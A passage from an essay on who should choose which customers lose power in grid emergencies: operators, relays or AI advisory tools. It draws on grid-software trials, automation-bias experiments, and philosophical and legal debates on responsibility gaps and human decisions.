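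GridOptions also searches for ways to avoid cutting anyone's power and has no part in choosing who loses it. Avoiding that choice may be the most valuable thing such a tool can do, but it leaves the operator without help when rerouting fails. Its developers list voltage among the objectives they might add. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that the tool still needs a measure of how uncertain its results are, which an operator would want before cutting off a town based on a forecast.

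Speed is the main obstacle to using such tools closer to an emergency. NESO, the British system operator, reviewed software that optimizes the layout of the network and found that trials were promising but limited to test environments or minor control-room support. The products did not connect to the operators' main control systems, and calculations that include voltage were too slow for decisions within the day. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests a search method on real data from European grids, with the goal of finishing in under 15 minutes. That would be fast enough for a shortage that builds over an afternoon, but too slow for an emergency such as a runaway train.

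### Assistants built on language models

RTE's proposal is broader than GridOptions. Marot and colleagues want one assistant to replace the dozens of screens in a control room. It would rank the operator's tasks, show only the information relevant to each, recommend actions and learn from the operator's replies. They warn that if its recommendations are persuasive, staff may rely on them too heavily and lose the expertise they need when the assistant fails. They therefore recommend that operators keep solving problems by hand as part of their training. In 2020 the proposal consisted of a design and guidelines for building and testing it.

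Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have since made parts of the design easier to build. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. They note that the reliability standards for North American grids alone run to 1,926 pages, and that an operator may need to find the right passage in an emergency. A language model searches the procedures and suggests an action, which is then tested on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, before the operator acts on it. A language model can produce a fluent recommendation that would overload a line, and the physical simulation should catch that error.

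Choi and colleagues keep a person in charge because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The only result they report is from a preliminary study in which a language model matched equipment names in a grid's real-time model to those in its planning model. This clerical work is useful, but very different from advising on a blackout.

A later presentation from the same laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is more ambitious. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki (2025) says operators most need help in emergencies, partly because they can face 1,000 alarms an hour. He wants the assistant to run 1,000 simulated scenarios in half an hour. He also describes SEA-IT, which uses a language model to interpret alarms. In his example, several substations have stopped sending measurements, lines are overloading and the frequency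 is falling. The tool presents a series of steps, such as rerunning the power-flow calculation or changing the output of power stations, and the operator answers yes or no to each. It also displays a warning of a possible energy emergency and the relevant procedure. None of the steps in the example disconnects a customer. Kroposki notes that US security rules for the grid do not currently allow cloud services, so the model has to run on the utility's own computers.

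*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support grid operators in real time. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes more modest everyday uses, forecasting demand and deciding which maintenance to do first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A regulator would ask for that record after a sacrifice decision.

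| Tool | What it offers the operator | Furthest reported use |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Plans for rerouting power, with the predicted loading of lines | Next-day planning in a working control room |
| AlphaZero demonstration | Switching actions to relieve an overload | Simulation |
| RTE's assistant | Ranked tasks, relevant information and recommendations | Design |
| eGridGPT | Procedures, and suggestions tested on a digital twin | Preliminary test on equipment names |
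| SEA-IT | Explanations of alarms and steps to approve | Worked example in a presentation |

None of the developers reports using these tools to choose whom to disconnect in a live emergency. Load-shedding relays have a long record in real emergencies, but the evidence for advisory software still comes from planning, simulation and experiments on other kinds of decisions.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

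Many human-factors researchers think it is a mistake for a tool that has ranked the options to simply display the best one, because people tend either to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking (automation bias) or to ignore it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that explaining the recommendation does not solve the problem, since people often pay little attention to the explanation. He instead proposes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option the person is considering.

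*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* offers a medical illustration.

The software in that 2025 clinical case study filters out unlikely skin conditions, then lists several plausible ones with the signs for and against each.

At Commerce, a display of this kind would have let the person deciding compare Track 4, with its slow switch and nearby houses, to the empty track beside railroad land.

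Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of Miller's idea because it compares the strengths and weaknesses of several plans. But it applies only half of the idea, since operators cannot yet enter a plan of their own and see how it compares. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written with TenneT, finds that assistance still goes only from the tool to the operator. The yes-or-no questions in SEA-IT are even further from Miller's idea.

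Experiments give his proposal partial support. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw a model's prediction with the evidence for it, and others saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who saw only the evidence. When the model was right, the evidence group gave a different answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the prediction group. The two groups took about the same time.

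The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was wrong on half of them, an error rate no control room would accept. If the same rates held for a better model, recommendations would lead to fewer mistakes once the model was right about 76 percent of the time. The threshold is probably lower, since people who avoid one wrong answer may still choose another. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, it strongly suggested the wrong price, and everyone chose that price.

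In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without recommendations, but people who received them needed less evidence before saying yes, and those who knew more about the task were no less affected. A grid controller might likewise agree too readily that customers must lose power. But exploring the evidence without a recommendation took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions in which the person has time to explore.

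The experiment closest to an infrastructure emergency favors giving people both a summary of the information and a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical professionals limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants made correct decisions more often with both than with no support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, and neither kind of support slowed them down. The study was small and found no significant difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation, so it does not prove that the recommendation caused the improvement.

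The timing of the recommendation may matter as much as whether there is one. In these cases it appeared at the end, when many participants had already reached a provisional decision, and some used it to check their reasoning. A controller facing a shortage that afternoon could do the same, choosing a set of feeders first and then comparing it with the program's. A dispatcher with a runaway train would probably need the recommendation at the start, when it is most likely to replace his judgment.

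## The case for delegating the choice to spare the operator

An advisory program can show an operator a better set of feeders to cut, but the operator still has to make the choice and live with it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, treats that burden as a harm in its own right and argues that sparing people from it can be a good reason to let a machine choose. Unlike the protection engineers, Danaher, a legal scholar, does not rely on speed, so his argument would also cover a shortage that the operator had hours to consider. He accepts the awkward consequence that when the machine chooses, there may be nobody to fairly blame for the result.

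### Why a choice can leave a moral cost

Danaher calls a choice tragic when a person can meet one moral obligation only by sacrificing another, so that some moral "taint" remains whatever the person does. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50.

Some philosophers deny that the doctor faces a real dilemma. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Another is that the duties can be weighed. If saving the younger patient would add more years of healthy life, the doctor has a duty to save that patient and no longer has a duty to save the other.

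Danaher replies with the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops that belief entirely when he finds that the date was a Saturday. A man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and picks Aruba, may still wish he had seen New York. Similarly, a doctor who saves one patient still feels the duty to the other, even if the choice was right.

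Danaher draws on the philosopher Lisa Tessman to give two reasons to think this happens often. Values such as freedom and security can't be measured on a single scale, and each person is unique, so helping one does not cancel a duty to another. Philosophers dispute both claims, and Danaher does not try to settle them. He says they need only seem true to the person deciding, or leave that person unsure, because doubt alone will keep the person wondering.

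This fallback makes the argument easier to accept but also weakens it. Delegating the choice to a machine removes the operator's distress but not any real moral burden. If the burden exists only in the operator's mind, delegation may remove it, but so might training or counseling.

Danaher's argument applies to only some load shedding, because not every power cut is tragic in this sense. Tessman separates true dilemmas from conflicts in which one duty plainly overrides the other. Blacking out a shopping mall for an hour to save a region's supply looks like the second kind. Cutting power to a street where someone depends on an electric breathing machine is closer to the doctor's choice.

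### Denying, accepting or delegating

In Danaher's account, people cope with tragic choices by denying the conflict, accepting responsibility for it, or passing the decision to someone else. Denial, which he calls illusionism, keeps people cheerful and able to act. But it requires them not to look closely at what they are doing, and it can collapse when the conflict recurs.

Accepting responsibility has a better reputation because it builds moral character and is honest about the sacrifice. But Danaher worries that when a conflict has no right answer, critics can always condemn the person for not choosing the other way. They may also blame the wrong person. He cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who is blamed for a system they had little control over.

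People commonly delegate decisions to doctors, lawyers and coin tosses. Danaher borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in which two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field take the dispute to an arbitrator. An arbitrator who only told them to divide it fairly would be useless, because they had come to find out what a fair division would be. But people who always delegate may lose the ability to judge for themselves, and the burden usually passes to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material all day so that other people don't have to see it.

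A machine removes the second of these problems, as long as machines do not suffer over their decisions, which Danaher considers a safe assumption for present technology. He adds that people should delegate only choices that really are tragic, and only to a system they trust to be reliable and to handle the moral trade-offs. They should also keep enough hard decisions for themselves to stay in practice.

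The relief also depends on whether others blame the operator. If a utility lets a program choose the feeders and then blames the operator for the program's choice, the operator gains nothing. Danaher thinks most of the benefit comes earlier, when people accept that the choice is not the operator's to make. He offers no evidence from control rooms, and his main example of people harmed by deciding for others is the content moderators.

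### How societies hide the choice

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examines how societies allocate scarce goods when lives are at stake. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book considers markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom, and finds each of them untenable. Societies therefore tend to cycle through methods. They adopt one, people object in the name of the values it neglects, and a reform follows that will meet objections of its own. These repeated changes soften the impact of the choice.

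A society can also avoid noticing that it has made a choice. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints a thought experiment that Calabresi put to his students. A deity offers society any gift it wants, except saving lives, in return for killing a thousand randomly chosen young people horribly each year. Nearly all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the automobile, which at the time killed about 55,000 people a year. Traffic deaths are probably easier to accept because nobody has to name the victims in advance or consent to their deaths.

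Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013), in *Tragic choices and moral compromise*, apply Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory to kidney transplants in the United States. Under the theory, public policy should limit the tragedy and deal with what remains in the least offensive way. Giving kidneys to the patients in whom they will last longest advances the first goal, while allocating them first come, first served treats patients equally and advances the second. Neither value can be fully satisfied, so Hoffmaster and Hooker recommend compromise, both within each policy and over time as one policy replaces another.

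In a power shortage, software that finds a way to reroute electricity limits the tragedy. Danaher's proposal applies only to the tragic choices that remain. A utility would do better to make a choice unnecessary than to spare operators from making it, if the same effort could achieve either.

### The responsibility gap

The idea that a machine's choice might leave nobody responsible comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. For example, someone who uses a candle normally and burns down the house is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because candles are not supposed to explode.

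Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The owner gave no such command. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning method but could not have predicted what the system would learn in that building. A promise that the system performs well on average does not settle who is responsible for this failure. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and unjust to punish people for what they could not control. He noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

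Matthias's argument does not apply to every automatic device. He holds the programmer responsible for what a machine does when the programmer writes each instruction and anyone can inspect it. An ordinary load-shedding relay works this way, so it creates no responsibility gap in his sense, however fast it acts. A program that had learned for itself which feeders to cut might create one.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and a machine that learns can act in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible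 for the deaths in it. He makes an exception for weapons that are only imprecise. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible when one does.

Danaher accepts that delegation can open this kind of responsibility gap, and he defends it because he sees it as a chance to stop punishing people for choices that had no good answer. Matthias saw the gap as a problem for law and morality, and Sparrow saw it as a reason for prohibition.

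### Whether anyone remains responsible

Many philosophers reply that responsibility does not disappear so easily. Danaher reports that Sven Nyholm compares a machine to a subordinate. People are responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, even without controlling every movement, and the same can be true of machines. Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is ever a responsibility gap. He argues that if the harm traces back to a human, that person is responsible, and otherwise it makes no sense to demand a culprit. The second half of his argument is closer to Danaher's view than it looks, since Tigard and Danaher would both tell a victim to stop searching for someone to blame.

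The most direct challenge comes from Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people who delegate a decision lose none of their responsibility for the outcome. In a case Danaher adapts from him, the managers of a hospital let a machine divide the budget among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and on Di Nucci's view, using a machine does not excuse them.

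Danaher first answers that choosing an arbitrator is a different act from deciding the dispute. The farmers may have been right to go to arbitration even if the arbitrator divides the field badly. This answer works less well for a program that ranks feeders. An arbitrator brings independent judgment, whereas the program applies harm weights the utility supplied, so the utility has already made much of the decision.

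Danaher also answers that sympathy for people in tragic situations should make us slower to blame those who delegate, and that perhaps nobody should be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, with or without a machine. The second answer may weaken the case for delegating, because if it is right, an operator who chooses in person deserves no blame either, and the remedy is to stop blaming operators. Danaher would reply that people find this very hard to do, and that machines might break the habit of blaming. He does not test this prediction about how the public will behave after a blackout.

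*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral gap has won enough agreement to settle the matter, though legal liability is easier to assign by convention. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute persists partly because the two sides inherit an older disagreement about what responsibility is, especially how much reactions such as resentment matter to it.

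Matthias has moved toward a practical answer, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. For a power cut, the equivalent would be to pursue the utility rather than the operator on shift.

### Carelessness

People may make a choice less carefully if nobody will be held responsible for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous systems may become so diffuse that it loses its force, and that responsibility gaps make damage and losses more likely.

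As Gogoshin (2024) explains in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain more control over events and have fewer accidents later.

Companies may also exploit the gap. Danaher discusses "agency laundering", in which an organization hides its own part in a harm behind a complicated system. The scholars who coined the term point to Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its advertising software after the software helped advertisers reach antisemitic audiences. To guard against this, Danaher would require organizations to justify a delegation openly before they make it and to show that the choice is truly tragic.

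Britain's load-shedding scheme gives the worry some support, since its rules let network companies choose whom to cut first and some companies gave the choice little thought. This suggests that a rule written in advance can be careless, though it does not prove that a named person would have taken more care.

Gogoshin is less troubled by the gap than most. She argues that blame and punishment already do a good deal of harm, and that AI does not threaten the things worth keeping, such as encouraging people to behave well. But she too wants more attention on the people and agendas behind the machines. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing Danaher's article for Jotwell in 2022, welcomed its challenge to her assumptions and suggested that his reasoning could extend to drone operators and to people who review police body-camera footage. She still expected to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps.

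### What the victims are owed

Sparrow's case rests on what is owed to the dead as well as on deterrence. He says that grieving relatives are "entitled to an answer", including who was responsible and what their reasons were. A power cut is not an act of war, but the family of someone who died when a breathing machine stopped could reasonably ask the same questions.

Danaher cites a European Commission report that divides the responsibility gap into parts. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it, take the blame or pay compensation. Before a harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody willing to take on that duty. Danaher's argument is strongest on blame. He would cover unexpected harm through social insurance funds, so victims could receive money without proving anyone's fault. A utility could likewise explain each cut publicly without naming the operator. The argument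 doesn't require a utility to stop checking its list of critical loads, and leaving nobody with that duty would be hard to defend.

Danaher's argument conflicts with the victims' interest in an explanation. He considers an objection from debates about algorithmic fairness, that programs make tragic choices harder to bear because someone has to write down trade-offs that a human judge could leave vague. He concedes that this can happen, but replies that designers can build a system that weighs the factors opaquely, and that in tragic cases this may sometimes be better. An opaque system might well spare the engineers that burden, but it would also leave the utility unable to tell a family why their street lost power.

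*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which cites Danaher, describes a "consent gap" in teams of robots, where no identifiable consent authorizes what a robot physically does. Electricity customers are in a similar position if a program chooses which of them lose power by a method that neither they nor their representatives were asked to approve.

### One power cut, decided four ways

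In the earlier five-feeder example, the operator must shed 100 MW and there is a clinic on feeder C. Cutting B, C and E would black out the clinic, but cutting B, D and E would spare it.

Suppose relays control B, C and E. The frequency falls, the breakers open and the clinic loses power before the operator has read the alarm. The operator may be upset, but an engineer made the choice, perhaps years ago. Matthias would hold the people who set the relay responsible, so sparing the operator does not depend on a responsibility gap. But if the clinic opened after the engineer drew up the list, nobody ever weighed its patients against the customers on D, and everyone escapes the burden through something closer to illusionism than to delegation.

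A ranked list does much less to spare the operator. It shows a total harm of 13 for one set and 15 for the other, with the clinic marked, but the operator still has to decide. The operator may be reassured if the ranking supports the choice, but there is now also a record of exactly which harm he or she accepted. If the list is wrong because of a mistyped weight, the problem resembles one that Sparrow raises about fighter pilots, who make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

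If the operator calls a supervisor, the burden moves to someone who may have more authority and experience, and may be better able to bear it. But a supervisor who takes every such call ends up in the same position as the content moderators, and the operator still has to open the breakers.

The responsibility gap that Danaher defends arises only when a program has learned its own way of choosing and acts without approval. In that case, nobody assigned the clinic a weight or chose during the shift to cut it off. This kind of program may spare the staff the most, though someone still decided what it should learn and when to trust it. It would also be the hardest kind for people at the clinic to accept.

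The relay and the ranked list shift much of the burden to whoever wrote the rule or set the weights. Unlike the operator, that person has time, colleagues to consult and the chance to hear objections. The victims are also still hypothetical, which probably makes the choice easier to bear, as it does with road deaths, and easier to neglect.

Committees can dilute the burden further. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points out that group decisions can leave a responsibility gap even without a machine, if a person counts as responsible only when they could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three engineers vote unanimously to put feeder C in the first stage, when two votes would have been enough. No single engineer could have saved the clinic by voting differently. The utility could close that gap by having one engineer sign for the list, but that engineer would then carry much of the burden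 that the relay lifted from the operator.

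## The case for keeping the choice with a person

Danaher begins with how a choice affects the operator, while many lawyers and philosophers begin with how it affects the people harmed. Some of them think a person should make the choice even if a machine would make it slightly better. Accuracy figures cannot settle that disagreement, so anyone who favors automation has to address these critics' reasons for wanting a person to decide.

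### Trading people against one another

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over the banking district of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city center. It took about half an hour to establish that he was a confused man acting alone. He landed and did not resist arrest. Two years later, with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed a law allowing the defense minister to have a plane shot down if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six frequent air travelers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the shoot-down provision void.

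The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as "mere objects" if it shot down the plane to rescue others, which would violate the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. They rejected the arguments that people consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, that hostages become part of the weapon, and that people with only minutes left to live have less protection than others. They said the state must also protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. The dignity objection did not apply to an empty aircraft or to one carrying only the attackers.

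The judges objected to a statute that authorized the killing of innocent people in advance. Their objection was not to machines, since the law had left the decision to a minister. They left open how the criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. The ruling raises a difficulty for the protection engineers, because a trigger rule is also an authorization in advance.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister and chaired by a former judge of the same court, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court reviewing the circumstances afterwards may not find the driver culpable. The commission thought that programmers could not readily turn such judgments into general instructions. It concluded that true dilemmas,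 such as a choice between one life and another, cannot be clearly standardized or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another or choosing between them by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge says that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not choose by age.

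The philosopher Patrick Lin gives another reason to hold programs to a stricter standard. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), he points out that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", which law and ethics treat differently from decisions made on the spot. The chief dispatcher at Commerce had a few minutes and poor information. An engineer who wrote a rule sending runaway cars into Track 4 would have much less of an excuse, because they would have had months to notice the houses.

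But the German commission said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries in accidents may be justifiable, because the programmer does not know who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is beforehand in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them to save.

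Most load shedding looks more like vaccination than like shooting down an airliner, which would almost certainly kill everyone on board. Suppose a feeder serves 10,000 people and an hour without power raises each person's risk of dying by one in ten million. The expected number of deaths is 0.001, so a utility that made a thousand such cuts should expect about one death and could not predict who would die. Governments accept small, widely shared risks like this whenever they set a speed limit or decide how often to inspect a bridge, and few people think this treats anyone as an object.

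I would not stretch this reply to every sacrifice decision.

Fixed relay stages that cut off the same streets first every time do not meet the commission's condition that the program lower everyone's risk equally. The victims also stop being statistical once the utility knows who they are. If its records show that a house on feeder D has a patient on a breathing machine, cutting power to D is a choice about that patient. A dam engineer opening the gates above an occupied farm is even closer to the case of the minister and the plane.

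The commission's own rules also show how hard it is to write good ones. It ranked damage to property below injury to people, but admitted that this was doubtful where the damage might bring down a city's power grid. It also said that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. At Commerce, that might have meant sending the cars toward the switching crew on No. 3 track, who at least worked for the railroad, to spare the families, and few people would find that choice obviously right.

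### What nobody foresaw

A rule covers the situations its writers imagined. The Iberian relays, for example, kept disconnecting customers, a remedy for a power shortage, when the problem was high voltage. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar point about AI, which they say can manage uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with events outside its model. In new conditions, a system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They do not expect better technology to solve this, because they think crises in connected infrastructure will always bring surprises. People can at least notice that the problem is not the one they prepared for, and improvise.

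The German commission adds an argument about who is entitled to decide. It imagines a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and can either risk hitting them or drive over the cliff. A driver at the wheel decides whether to accept death. If a programmer has already decided, the driver has lost control over a matter of life and death, even if the programmer's choice is correct. This argument has little force in a control room, because the operator is not choosing whether to die, and someone else decides for the people on the feeder whether an operator or a system makes the choice.

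The argument from surprise is stronger, but people miss things too, especially under stress. Nobody in the San Bernardino office knew that the line ran downhill. The usual compromise is to let a person override the rule, but *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that this always helps. Huq reports that after the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from a simple sentencing formula in 2005, the differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was good at finding defective water pipes, under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

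These examples, though, involve routine decisions, where a program can learn from thousands of earlier cases. Huq himself considers machine decisions plausible only where officials make large numbers of them and have enough past data to predict well. An operator may have to choose between neighborhoods only a few times in a career, and the grid will be in a different state each time. The evidence against overrides is therefore weakest for the emergencies in which an operator would most want one. Overrides also take time, so nobody can stop a relay that operates within a fraction of a second.

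Designers can sometimes specify when a rule should stop. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a protocol for sorting casualties by drone, which checks for major bleeding, movement, consciousness and signs of life. It has a "violet" category because its designers thought it unethical to classify anyone as dead from a distance. A load-shedding program could similarly leave a feeder unranked and refer it to the operator if the feeder's list of critical loads is out of date. This works only for gaps that the designers know about.

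### The claim to a human decision

Another objection is that people who suffer a serious harm are entitled to a decision by someone who can understand their loss and give them reasons. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws in human judgment don't guarantee that a machine would be an improvement. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) says a human should keep the final say, or at least review the outcome, on matters such as access to essential services, which would surely include electricity.

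European law already contains a similar right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers generally read this as a prohibition with exceptions, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Britain now lets organizations automate most such decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. The prohibition still applies there to decisions that use special categories of personal data, such as health records.

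Neither version of Article 22 was written with blackouts in mind. A relay measures frequency and processes no personal data, so the rule probably does not apply to it. The rule might cover a program that chose which feeders to disconnect by consulting a register of patients with breathing machines, even in Britain. The program designed to protect vulnerable people would then face the stricter law, which would be a strange result.

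In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues describe workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States about software for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. Many participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but incapable of compassion or complex moral judgment. One German participant saw no point in bringing AI into ethical questions that people themselves could not agree on.

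Participants also valued what the researchers call "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria, for instance because of a family crisis or a personal promise. They knew human officials were inconsistent, and some liked this because a second official might approve what the first had refused. A few preferred a less accurate system because its decisions would be easier to overturn.

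Participants often thought that straightforward decisions needed no explanation or human review. One said that a parking fine needed no human judge if the photograph was completely accurate. For a stroke, they often put speed and accuracy first, and one Finnish participant remarked that a good explanation is little consolation to someone who has already died. The study was small, its scenarios were hypothetical and none of them concerned a power cut. Still, a blackout is urgent, like a stroke, and also has something in common with the moral questions that participants wanted people to decide.

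The best reply is that nobody gets a hearing in a blackout, whether a person or a machine decides. An operator who has to shed 100 MW sees feeder names and megawatts, and the people on feeder B can't plead with the operator any more than they could with a relay. Huq notes that American law does not promise them a hearing either. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the Supreme Court held that individuals have no right to take part personally in law-like decisions that affect many people at once. Some commentators think the right to a hearing begins when officials single out a few people on the facts of their own cases. Choosing among feeders that each serve thousands of people looks more like the kind of decision covered by *Bi-Metallic*.

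Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. Being looked over and dismissed by a hurried official may feel worse than receiving an impersonal result from a machine. He finds no general justification for a right to a human decision and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses the idea and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

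The reply works for a frequency emergency but less well for a shortage that lasts all afternoon. If the operator is rotating the cuts, the clinic on feeder C can telephone and ask for another hour to move its patients. This is what the participants meant by negotiability, and a program that accepted no calls would take it away. Negotiability also favors people who know whom to call, so a nursing home with an experienced manager might get an extra hour while a patient living alone does not.

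There are ways to involve people besides a hearing during the emergency. Huq argues that humans shape every machine decision, so the dispute is about when they take part. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", and looks for ways to involve people "before, after, and above the loop". Longo wants the people a triage system sorts to have access to information about its data and performance, and disadvantaged groups to have help contesting its decisions. A utility could offer all of this to its customers without putting a person in charge of the breakers.

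### Regret

The last objection concerns the person who chooses. Danaher borrowed Bernard Williams's idea that a duty can survive a right decision to override it. Philosophers call the surviving duty "moral residue", and Williams thought that a decent person should feel it. His best-known example is a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, which Williams called "agent-regret". Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he were too easily consoled.

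Williams also thought regret had a practical role. In *Politics and Moral Character*, he argued that only people who are reluctant to do something morally disagreeable when it is necessary are likely to refrain when it is not. An operator who hates cutting off a neighborhood will first look for one more way to reroute the power. Afterwards, that operator may also visit a clinic that lost power, apologize, and press the utility to buy it a generator. A machine has no such reluctance, so on this view it lacks part of what makes a person good at making these decisions.

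There is some evidence that people can feel remorse without being at fault. Longo cites research on remote drone operators, some of whom suffer "tragic remorse" even when they broke no rule and nobody held them responsible. Distance did not reliably protect them, because their screens could bring them close to people they had no way to help.

One objection is that an operator's regret does nothing for the people who die. If a program's choice would lead to two deaths and a conscientious operator's to three, the third family would hardly feel that the operator's regret made up for their loss. Other measures can also provide much of the practical value of regret. Engineers can give every disconnection a high harm weight, so that the program exhausts the alternatives first. A utility can require apologies, compensation and a review after each disconnection, which is more reliable than hoping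 that the person on shift is conscientious.

This answers Williams's practical point better than his moral one. A harm weight stays where the engineers set it even if the cuts become routine, but a compulsory apology is worth less than a sincere one. Still, if machines saved more lives than people did, it would be hard to defend leaving the choice with a person on the ground that a person would feel worse about the harm.

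### Relays and programs that weigh options

The engineers who put feeder C in the first stage compared the people on it with those on other feeders, or should have, and a fixed relay only carries out their decision. The German judges' objection to authorizing a sacrifice in advance applies to that decision. The engineers' best defense is the one the commission allowed, that they did not know who would be harmed and spread the risk evenly. For a program that weighs options during the emergency, this defense gets weaker as the program has more information. When it compares a clinic on C with a patient on D, it weighs identifiable people against each other, much as the commission said a car must not.

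The objection about surprise applies to both the relay and the learned program, and in one respect it is worse for the relay, which responds only to frequency. But engineers can work out beforehand what a relay will do in almost any conditions, including those in which it will do harm, which they cannot do for a program that has learned its own way of choosing.

The claim to reasons, by contrast, is mainly a problem for an opaque learned program, because it leaves the utility with no reasons to give. The people who set a relay, or who choose the published harm weights that a program adds up, can publish their reasons before anyone loses power and be questioned about them afterwards.

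Regret also depends on who made the choice. An engineer who learns that a patient died on a feeder she assigned to the first stage can feel what Williams's driver felt, because she chose that feeder. Someone who trained a program on old data and first heard of the feeder on the news may feel little more than a bystander would.

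## Can the choice be settled before the emergency?

A rule written in advance has to fit the emergency that comes. Load-shedding relays follow such rules, which roughly fit the 2019 emergency in Britain but not the 2025 one in Spain and Portugal. Rules for floods, fire weather and long power shortages are harder to write, and the people who write them usually leave part of the decision to whoever is on duty.

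### A river gauge in Illinois

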